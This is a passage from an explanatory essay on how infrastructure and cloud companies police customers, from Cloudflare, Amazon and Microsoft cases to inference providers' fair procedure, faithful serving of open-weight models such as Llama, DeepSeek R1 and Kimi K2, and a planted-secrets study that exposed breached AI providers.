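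Casual users accounted for most of the loss. About 87% of them left, compared with about half of the core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts. The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and nearly 1,500 newcomers posted there. For about two weeks, an automated tool scored their posts two to two and a half times higher than usual for toxicity and for attacks on people's identity.

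Halving a harassment forum might still spare many people a lot of misery, but the researchers could not tell because they had no reliable data on offline harassment. They also could not fully separate the effects of Cloudflare's decision from those of other companies' actions, the DDoS attacks and the publicity, which all came within weeks of one another.

Vu and colleagues report that activity later returned to its earlier level, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) uses the operator's public messages to trace how he kept the forum online. He spread its servers across several countries, bought his own hardware and built a filter against attacks, called KiwiFlare. When a fault at Cloudflare disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other services for several hours on 18 November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed up.

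Kiwi Farms users helped pay for the forum's independence, raising more than $150,000 in one week of February 2024 for lawsuits to defend its infrastructure (Van Schenck, *Replatformization*, 2024). *Replatformization and the expansion of the alt-tech ecosystem on kiwi farms* (Van Schenck, 2026) followed the forum from 2013 to 2025 and concluded that its efforts to rebuild grew in scale after each removal. Yen does not think infrastructure companies should give up on removals, since most sites lack such a skilled and determined operator.

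Removals by a social media platform have a different effect. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) found that when Reddit banned nearly 2,000 communities, 15.6% of the affected users left the site. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, although about 5% of users became far more toxic. Reddit controlled both the communities' content and the site where they met, whereas the operator of Kiwi Farms controlled his own database and could restore the forum wherever he found a connection.

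Even the police struggle with targets that can rebuild. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined two waves of seizures of websites that sold DDoS attacks. Before the first wave, the seized sites had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements settled at about 5,000. The second wave cut traffic to those replacements by 70%, but the traffic recovered within two weeks.

### Who should judge, and at which layer

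Engineers often describe the internet as a stack, with platforms such as Facebook at the top, internet access providers near the bottom, and hosts and security companies in between. Much of the argument about Cloudflare is about how far down the stack anyone should police content.

*Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2017) reports the digital rights group's warning that the site's removal set a dangerous precedent. The foundation later joined the American Civil Liberties Union and more than fifty other groups in a statement, Protect the Stack, arguing that infrastructure companies should stay out of content policing, with rare exceptions. One reason is that their tools are imprecise. Twitter can block a single post, but Amazon Web Services, which dropped the social network Parler in 2021, can deny service only to a whole site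 or account. Another is that a reader who finds a dead link cannot tell which company broke it or where to appeal. The groups also expect governments to take over any procedure that companies create for removing content. Competition may not help much, because every provider at one layer can give in to the same pressure.

The analyst Ben Thompson takes a more permissive view in Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation*. He thinks platforms at the top of the stack should have wide discretion because they amplify what people post, and because someone banned from Facebook can publish elsewhere. Companies further down decide whether a person can speak online at all, so the law should increasingly be their only test. But Thompson supported the removal of 8chan. He sees infrastructure companies as a backstop for when a platform refuses to do its job.

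Thompson also answered the complaint that removals are pointless because banned sites return. He argued that a site that is harder to find keeps its committed members but loses people who might have become committed. The Kiwi Farms data support this, since casual users left in much greater proportions than core members. His backstop is harder to defend, because before stepping in, Cloudflare must decide that a platform's moderation is bad enough to count as a refusal, which is the sort of judgment he wants infrastructure companies to avoid.

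Following the law is not neutral either. In 2018 Congress made platforms liable for activity related to sex trafficking, and Cloudflare then dropped Switter, a social network for sex workers. Thompson thought the platforms' response to this law had probably caused more harm than good. A company that tries to remove only what the law forbids will enforce the law's mistakes, and it may remove more than the law requires because it fears liability.

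Other critics argue that Cloudflare made an active choice to provide Kiwi Farms with a valuable service when it protected the forum. Carpenter (2022), in *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech*, argued that anti-trans trolls had taken advantage of the company's generosity. On this view, much of the harm fell on the forum's targets, who had no contract with Cloudflare and no say in its policy. Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* disputed the comparison with a fire department, because societies need fire departments to function and the internet could function without Cloudflare. But it also raised concerns about moving moderation further down the stack. When EFF declined to endorse a set of anti-hate policies that civil rights groups had proposed for internet companies, it agreed that online speech sometimes causes real damage.

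The critics are right that neutrality harmed people here, but Cloudflare had only a crude remedy. It could expose the whole forum to attackers who were themselves breaking the law, and hope that this would reduce the danger. It could not delete a threat or identify the person who had made it. Cloudflare admitted in its announcement that the block might make matters worse.

### What carries over to inference

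Cloudflare now sells inference as well as protection. Its 2022 post does not mention inference, but the distinction it draws between hosting and security clearly suggests that inference should be treated like hosting. A company that runs a model is at least as close to the content as a company that stores a web page, because its machines produce the answer. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* still defends the distinction, noting that American and European laws treat hosts, caches and mere conduits differently. If Cloudflare applied its hosting rules to inference, it could refuse lawful requests that it considered harmful, while still protecting a website devoted to the same subject under its security rules. This would be consistent, because withdrawing protection would expose someone to attack, whereas refusing a request would only mean declining to make something.

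Several objections to policing by infrastructure companies are therefore weaker for inference. A host's refusal takes effect without relying on criminal attackers. The host can also decline one request and answer the next, and it can explain a refusal in its reply. Companies that rent out bare processors are closer to Cloudflare's position in 2022, since their main sanction is to close the customer's account.

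An inference provider's decisions are harder for outsiders to check than Cloudflare's decision on Kiwi Farms. Kiwi Farms was a public website, so journalists, researchers and the forum's own members could read the posts and argue about whether Cloudflare had exaggerated the emergency. An inference provider usually has to judge private messages, so few people besides the customer can tell whether it was right to close an account. Due process matters more for inference providers because public criticism can do less to correct their mistakes.

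Inference providers could adopt, almost unchanged, the rule in Cloudflare's hosting policy that favours leaving decisions to the organisation closest to the content and restricting as little as possible. Prince and Starzak give the example of a shopping platform with millions of customers, which Cloudflare would not automatically cut off because one customer broke the rules. An inference provider could likewise ask an app's developer to deal with an abusive user before suspending the app. Cloudflare had no emergency exception ready in September 2022, so a provider could also improve on its policy by publishing one in advance that states what counts as an imminent threat, who decides, and how a customer can get the service back.

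Government pressure also applies to inference providers. Once a provider has refused one category of lawful requests, officials can ask it to refuse another and quote its earlier reasons. Inference providers may be easier to pressure than Cloudflare was, since a new filter attracts much less attention than the disappearance of a website.

How long a refusal lasts depends largely on who holds the model. The developer of a closed model is in a similar position to Reddit, because customers have nothing to take with them when they leave. A customer who loses access to an open-weight model is more like the operator of Kiwi Farms, but may only need to open an account with another host, whereas the operator had to spend months rebuilding his defences.

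## Cloud companies and WikiLeaks, Parler and an Israeli military unit

Cloudflare took away a website's protection when it dropped the site, but a cloud company can turn a website off because it rents out the storage and processors its customers' software runs on. Amazon did this to WikiLeaks in December 2010 and to the social network Parler in January 2021. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit. Both companies said they were enforcing terms the customers had accepted. Much of the argument was about who prompted the decision, what the company knew, and what chance the customer had to respond. An inference provider faces the same questions when it closes an account.

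### Amazon, WikiLeaks and the senator's staff

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing classified American diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Hackers tried to knock its site offline, so it moved to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. On Tuesday 30 November, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. They also urged other web hosts to boycott the site. Amazon had dropped WikiLeaks by the next day. Joe Lieberman, the committee's chairman, said the decision "should set the standard for other companies" (O'Dell, 2010, *Amazon Issues Statement re Dropping Wikileaks*).

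Amazon refused to comment for more than 24 hours, then denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted its decision. Its statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), cited terms of service that require customers to own or control the rights to their content and forbid content that would injure anyone. Gruber (2010), who writes about technology, thought this was a strong argument. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying. James Ball, a journalist who volunteered for WikiLeaks, replied that the site had published only 300 cables at that stage, and that news organisations had redacted all of them and discussed them with the US government (quoted in *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks*, 2010).

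Read literally, the clause about rights would also stop a newspaper from hosting a leaked memo. Many customers could be breaking a rule that broad, so the breach alone doesn't explain why Amazon enforced it against WikiLeaks that week.

Accounts also differ on what Lieberman's office wanted. Kyiv Post describes questions, whereas CRN's *Amazon* mentions early reports that the office had asked Amazon to sever its ties with WikiLeaks. The difference may matter less than it seems, because AWS said that it did not screen customers in advance. A company that reviews customers only after complaints lets the people who complain decide which customers it reviews. An official can then get a customer removed by asking about it, without making a threat, and the company can truthfully say that it applied its own terms. Amazon may have believed its statement and still not have acted against WikiLeaks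 if nobody had called.

This kind of informal pressure is hard to challenge in court. In the Mountain Bell case, a county attorney had threatened prosecution, which gave the judges a specific act to rule on. Nobody reported such a threat from Lieberman's staff. A company that receives a formal order can contest its legal basis before a judge. When officials only telephone the company, its customer has to prove that the government caused the company's decision, usually without knowing what was said. Human Rights First (2010) therefore asked Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to disclose which parts of the government had contacted Amazon and how the company decided whether to comply with such requests.

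### Parler's last day on Amazon

Parler presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. AWS had hosted it since 2018. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, recounts how the relationship ended. AWS said it had received reports around the time of the 2020 presidential election of posts encouraging violence, and had raised them with Parler repeatedly over several weeks. Parler's managers said AWS had seemed keen to expand their business together.

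On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and Parler reported a 355% increase in app installations. Parler also admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence". On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said Parler had no effective way of complying with AWS's terms and posed a real risk to public safety. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January.

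Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to make AWS restore the service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard the request three days later and refused it on 21 January. AWS had given her examples of the posts, which she declined to quote to avoid amplifying them. Parler did not deny that the posts broke AWS's rules.

Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. As evidence, it said AWS had left Twitter alone although Twitter's users posted similar material. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed, and Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had ever discussed it. Parler also claimed that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a serious breach. Rothstein replied that the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the customer, which it had after any breach. A third claim, that AWS had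 improperly interfered with Parler's business, failed largely because of these findings.

Rothstein accepted that Parler might suffer irreparable harm, but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She also thought that forcing AWS to host violent posts so soon after the riot would be against the public interest. Parler could not rely on the First Amendment, which restrains governments, not private companies. Her ruling decided only whether AWS had to restore the service while the case continued, and Parler could still pursue its claims.

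AWS had strong reasons to act quickly, given the backlog and what had happened in Washington that week, but its procedure was weaker. A customer who read only the 30-day clause would have thought it had a month to improve, when it had whatever time AWS chose to give. Rothstein's reading of the contract was straightforward, so other customers who sign similar terms can expect little help from a court. She ruled within ten days of the lawsuit, but Parler was offline as a social network throughout. On the day of her decision it had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*.

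### How Microsoft investigated without opening the files

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that the unit used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give it a separate area of Azure. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. According to a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2025), sources in the unit told the journalists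 that it had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry after earlier reports and employee protests. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

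Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the method to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He explained that the investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft's records contained evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but it has never published a list of them. The ministry kept other services, including AI translation and help with cybersecurity.

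Records like these can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was and which AI tools the customer paid for. Staff emails may describe what the customer was building, but neither source shows what is in a recording. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments, so the company's finding relied partly on what outsiders had revealed. The first review failed, which suggests that investigators learn little from invoices when they don't know what they are looking for.

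The method also depends on employees being candid. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not told headquarters everything they knew about Unit 8200's use of Azure. Several of those managing the unit's projects had served in it or were reservists.

A senior Microsoft executive told the ministry of the findings late in the week before Smith's announcement, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, according to the company's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

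Microsoft could not end the surveillance by cutting off its services, and the unit had probably moved the recordings before the company acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and reported that the unit had moved it hastily after the Guardian's article, perhaps to AWS. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was doing no harm to military operations, though an official in that position had good reason to play down any damage. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) expected that moving to another provider would take time and might make intelligence analysis less efficient for a while.

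### Too little or too much

Many human rights groups welcomed Microsoft's decision but wanted more. Amnesty International asked for a review of all the company's contracts with Israel. *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, credited Microsoft with enforcing its own standards but complained that it had not disclosed its full findings or said exactly which services it had suspended. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal that would have made Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks worked (The National, 2026).

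Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and said its factual findings had not changed. It promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews as circumstances change. It had also created an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse. The Institute for Human Rights and Business reports in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left and that Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French one. The institute observed that outside journalism, not complaints from staff, had triggered all this.

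On 7 December 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that two advocacy groups had complained about data stored at Microsoft's Dutch facility. The groups said a whistleblower's evidence linked the data to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians.

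Other critics thought that Microsoft should not have acted at all. The Ynet opinion article *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel* accused it of bowing to activists, applying a double standard and damaging trust in its cloud. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* treated the decision as proof that a foreign company could disable part of a country's defences. Announcing the decision, Smith had told employees that in every country Microsoft applied its rule against supporting mass surveillance of civilians. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because they would need to know what Microsoft found and how it had treated similar customers elsewhere. Publishing more of the findings would help answer both groups of critics.

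Berger sees value in a company acting as a check on surveillance, since courts tend to defer to governments on national security. But he doubts that technology companies are well placed to make these judgments. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, he asks, should it also worry about what a government does in Word or Excel? He also expects security agencies to avoid private providers if sudden cut-offs become common.

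Some customers can negotiate protection in advance. According to leaked documents described by The Wire, Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their policies change. If the report is accurate, Israel negotiated a promise of service that Parler, on standard terms, did not have. Small customers of an inference provider are unlikely to get such a promise, which is a good reason to include fair procedure in the standard terms.

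### Comparing the three decisions

| | Amazon and WikiLeaks | Amazon and Parler | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Questions from Senate staff, though Amazon denied their influence | Capitol riot, after weeks of complaints about posts | Newspaper investigation |
| Evidence | Public documents and a broad rule about rights | Posts that Parler did not deny were in breach | Business records, supported by press reports |
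| Notice | None reported | One day, after earlier warnings that Parler disputed | Several days, after seven weeks of publicity |
| Appeal | None reported | Court hearing after the site was already offline | Chance to show that its use complied |
| Ease of replacement | Few hosts could withstand the attacks on the site | Only a basic page after ten days | Data reportedly moved before the cut-off |

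Microsoft followed the best procedure of the three companies, and that procedure benefited a powerful military agency that could move its data before losing access. Parler, whose business depended on staying online, had only a day's notice. It would be fairer to give the most protection to customers with the fewest alternatives.

For inference, those are usually the customers of closed models. A firm that has built its product around a closed model can lose that product if its account is closed, so the model's developer should offer the fullest procedure. A short notice period and a refund may be enough for a customer who can move an open-weight model to another host.

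### What fair procedure would require

Before cutting off a customer, an inference provider should send a written notice that names the rule, describes the conduct and sets a deadline for fixing it. This would prevent disputes like the one between AWS and Parler over how serious the earlier warnings were. The contract should also reserve immediate suspension for a short list of emergencies, such as a threat to life or an attack in progress, because a notice period does not protect the customer if any breach counts as an emergency, as it did in Parler's contract.

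Advance notice gives a dishonest customer time to finish what it is doing. Unit 8200 apparently used the weeks after the Guardian's article to move its archive, and someone using a model to plan a cyberattack might speed up. In such cases the provider should suspend access first and explain why immediately afterwards. It can often limit the suspension to one end user or one kind of request, much as Microsoft disabled particular services and left others running.

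Microsoft's way of gathering evidence would suit companies that only rent out processors, because those companies ordinarily have no prompts to read. It would work less well for companies that run models, since a toxicology laboratory and a poisoner can have identical bills. Companies that run models will sometimes have to read prompts. They could begin with account records, read only the exchanges that those records or an automatic filter give them reason to suspect, and tell the customer afterwards what they read.

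EFF wants Google and Amazon to restrict services when there is a credible risk of serious human rights harm, without waiting for definitive proof. Berger wants companies to be extremely cautious before they cut off an agency that depends on them. Both positions are reasonable if a temporary suspension requires less evidence than a permanent ban. Credible evidence of serious harm could justify a suspension of a few days, but the provider should have to prove the breach before banning the customer permanently.

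An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and has the authority to reverse it. It also needs a deadline, after which the provider restores the account unless it can show that doing so would be dangerous. A judge heard Parler's case carefully, but her job was to apply the contract, which gave AWS the right to do what it did. Customers would be better off if the terms included a right of appeal, which a court could then enforce.

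Amazon's dispute with WikiLeaks calls for a different safeguard. A provider should record every official who contacts it about a customer, ask for the request in writing, and tell the customer who made it and whether the law required compliance. If the law forbids telling the customer, the provider could publish the number of such requests and disclose the details when it can. It should also check whether other customers are breaking the rule it cites against this one. A company that had dropped others for the same breach before any official called could deny acting under government pressure much more believably than Amazon did.

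When a provider removes a model, every customer who uses it loses access at once, including those who have done nothing wrong. The provider should give the developer its reasons and a chance to reply, as it would with a customer accused of a breach. Unless the danger is immediate, it should also announce a closing date and keep the model running until then. For an open-weight model, it should state which version it served and with what settings, so that customers can find the same version and settings at another host.

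## One open model, many hosts: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Llama

A customer who switches hosts for an open-weight model gets the same model only if the new host runs it the same way. Tests since 2024 have found that a single model's answers can vary a good deal between hosts, and hosts have often not explained why. Some differences come from changes that save money, some from bugs the host has not noticed, and a few from deliberate attempts to improve the model. A rule requiring faithful serving would have to address all three.

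### How the same weights give different answers

Quantization is the best-known cause. It rounds the model's parameters, which slightly changes the odds of each possible next token. A short answer may come out the same, but in a long one a single different token can change everything after it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, therefore tests hosts with competition maths problems that need very long answers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, these problems reveal damage from quantization that shorter tests miss, as well as faults in the cache where a host stores earlier calculations for reuse.

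Prompt format matters because a model receives one continuous string of text. The host's software joins the instructions, the conversation and the descriptions of available tools, using a template that marks where each part begins. To use a tool, the model must write a request in a strict format that the software can recognise and pass on. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's near-perfect tool calling on vLLM, a program for running models. Tool calls kept failing, and a newer version of the templates published with the models fixed the problem. A host could therefore have used the model maker's own files and still served the model badly.

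Settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, can do similar damage. When users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before answering, Moonshot traced many of them to wrong settings. It now enforces a fixed temperature for this kind of reasoning on its own service.

Other changes are deliberate. A host can put hidden instructions before the customer's own, or add a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model or replaces the model's answers. It can reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It can watermark its output by nudging the choice of words so that it can recognise the text later. It can also train the model further, which changes the parameters. The customer sees only the answer and usually has nothing to compare it with.

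### A statistical test for Llama

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could make that comparison. They used Meta's open-weight Llama models, so they could run a reference copy themselves. Comparing one answer with another would not work, because a model chooses tokens partly at random and the same copy will answer the same question differently each time. The test compares batches of answers instead:

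1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. One set had 25, each of which gave the model a short passage from Wikipedia and asked it to continue.
2. The auditor runs each prompt about ten times on the reference copy and ten times on the host's endpoint (the address at which a host offers a particular model), with the same settings.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program measures the share of positions at which both have the same character.
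4. The program averages these shares for pairs of reference answers, for pairs of endpoint answers, and for mixed pairs with one of each. It then calculates a distance:

   *distance = average for reference pairs + average for endpoint pairs − 2 × average for mixed pairs*

5. To see what chance alone would produce, the program repeatedly draws two batches from the reference copy and calculates the distance between them. It flags the endpoint if the endpoint's distance is larger than nearly all of these.

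Suppose two reference answers match at 10% of positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 10% on average, the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0, as it should be for identical models. If they match at 8.5%, the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.17 = 0.03. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

Gao and her colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected quantized and watermarked copies 77.4% of the time (the median across changes). It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from the full-precision original, so the later audit accepted either as faithful. It always detected when a different model had been substituted, except between some closely related versions of Llama, where it succeeded about three times in four.

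In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three of the four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Every endpoint at Microsoft's Azure, DeepInfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but Gao and colleagues say the company did not see the results before publication.

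Some gaps were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was 0.03 away from the reference copy, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers to one sample prompt varied noticeably less than the reference copy's, which could have several causes. A large distance also does not always mean worse answers, since distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test.

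Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect answers. Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers, and Together AI mentioned quantization. Together AI still passed, so either it had not quantized the models in the audit or the test missed the effect. The results are dated because hosts have moved on to newer models, but they show that well-known companies were serving altered versions of a popular model without saying so.

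### DeepSeek R1 and a retrained rival

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 avoided or slanted its answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. A developer can add this kind of censorship through training or through a filter on its own servers, but the weights contain only what was trained. An American host that ran R1 exactly as released would therefore have kept the trained censorship but not any filter on DeepSeek's servers.

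Perplexity, an American AI search company, decided to retrain R1 because of those habits. It complained that it could not use the model's reasoning without first dealing with its bias and censorship, eWeek reported. The problem also affected questions outside Chinese politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor asking what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

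Perplexity released the retrained model in February 2025 as R1 1776. Human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. The company then built a multilingual classifier to detect text about these topics and used it to pick 40,000 prompts. It fine-tuned R1 on selected questions and answers and published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

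To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model as uncensored and reports that it scored on par with the original in maths and reasoning. But the company wrote the test and ran the grading, and a test for evasion doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or fair. Similar benchmark scores also don't rule out other changes in the model. When Gao and her colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

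R1 1776 did not violate faithful serving, because Perplexity renamed the model and disclosed the change. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* lists it under that name, with a note that Perplexity had retrained it to remove censorship. Anyone who wanted the original could still get it. Perplexity had been less open with Llama in 2024, when it served the model under Meta's name although the model's answers failed every test.

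It is harder to call R1 1776 neutral about content. Perplexity chose the topics and the example answers, and it corrected for the Chinese government's taboos but not for anyone else's. But serving R1 unchanged would not have been neutral either, since it would have applied that government's restrictions to people who don't live under it. Serving a model faithfully only guarantees that customers get the developer's choices, good or bad. The best a host can do is offer both versions under different names. A law requiring hosts to run every model exactly as released would have stopped the people most able to remove the Chinese government's censorship from doing so.

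### Kimi K2 and the developer as examiner

Moonshot had a commercial reason to check how other companies hosted Kimi K2, because customers who got a bad version might blame the model. Its first tool for this, the K2 Vendor Verifier, concentrates on tool calling. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends a host the same conversations and tool descriptions that Moonshot has already run on its own service, then compares the results. One score measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on the official service, counting both missed and unnecessary calls. The other measures how many of the calls have the correct format.

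In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 on its faster Turbo service. At Fireworks AI it made 1,703, about 13% fewer than on the standard service. Every call at all three had the correct format, so a customer who checked only for errors would have found nothing wrong. But an assistant that looks things up less often may answer from memory more often, and in a long task each missing lookup can affect later steps.

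Moonshot later found a large gap between its own service and another company's on a general benchmark. After testing many hosts, it concluded that such gaps were widespread. When it released Kimi K2.6, it published a broader verifier, which adds tests of image reading, long answers and programming, and checks that the host enforces the right settings. Running the full verifier took about 15 hours on 16 processors, far more computing than most customers would devote to checking a host. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard, and it gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers start using the models.

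Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and it treats its own service as correct by definition when it scores them. It has published most of the tests, so hosts can rerun them and dispute a bad result, but it has withheld the largest programming test because of the software that test depends on. An independent body would be a more trustworthy examiner, even if it used the same tests.

Audits from 2026 show similar problems among unofficial sellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 without going through the developer. The researchers used a tool that identifies a model from its answers, then applied Gao's test to eight model configurations at three of the services, and the two methods broadly agreed. At one service, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on maths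 and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. Later in the year, Wu and colleagues tested intermediaries and found that discount sellers' answers often differed from the official ones, which suggests that the problem persists.

### Planted secrets

None of these tests can show what happens to a prompt after the model has answered it. To find out, Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each contained a unique web address and working keys to an empty AWS account. If a person or program visited the address or tried the keys, the researchers knew which prompt had been read.

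HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that attackers had broken into three providers. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

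Some of the prompts stolen from the other two providers carried a request for zero data retention (ZDR), which asks the host not to routinely store prompts or answers. Moore wrote that such a request doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. In one marketplace, which Dragos did not name, requests went to whichever reseller charged least, and a reseller could keep customers' prompts by switching on logging. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that the resellers Dragos traced seemed to be private individuals working from home, who made single login attempts on servers the researchers had set up as a test. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had visited the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data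 collection.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published its own explanation on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them, even when the request was marked for zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored addresses and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders. If this account is right, the company violated its customers' privacy settings while trying to keep its service secure.

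On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and taken 125 endpoints off its ZDR list. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of the 125 were removed only as a precaution, and that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company notified customers who might have been affected. It also began adapting the Dragos method for regular use and checking whether hosts secretly forward requests to third parties. Endpoints must pass validation before returning to the ZDR list.

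In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, the developer Senko Rašić (2026) wrote that the ZDR setting had turned out to be "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". He was right, because OpenRouter could only limit requests to hosts that had promised not to keep them, and until November it had no regular test of whether they kept that promise. He also wrote that there had been no security breach, which was wrong, since Dragos found three.

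OpenRouter was now enforcing standards on hosts, and it could hurt them by withholding traffic. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), the three providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November, and sent none after that date. Phala sold inference on hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading prompts, but it had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed this protection.

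OpenRouter had good reason to act quickly, since customers' passwords and keys might be leaking. But its announcement did not name the three providers or explain how they differed from others that had leaked data. Together AI's *Security event* (2026), for example, told customers about leaked prompts from June and July, yet Together AI is not among the providers Miller names. There may be a sound reason for treating them differently, but outsiders cannot judge it. OpenRouter's notices also would not have reached people who bought directly from the three hosts and needed to replace their keys just as urgently.

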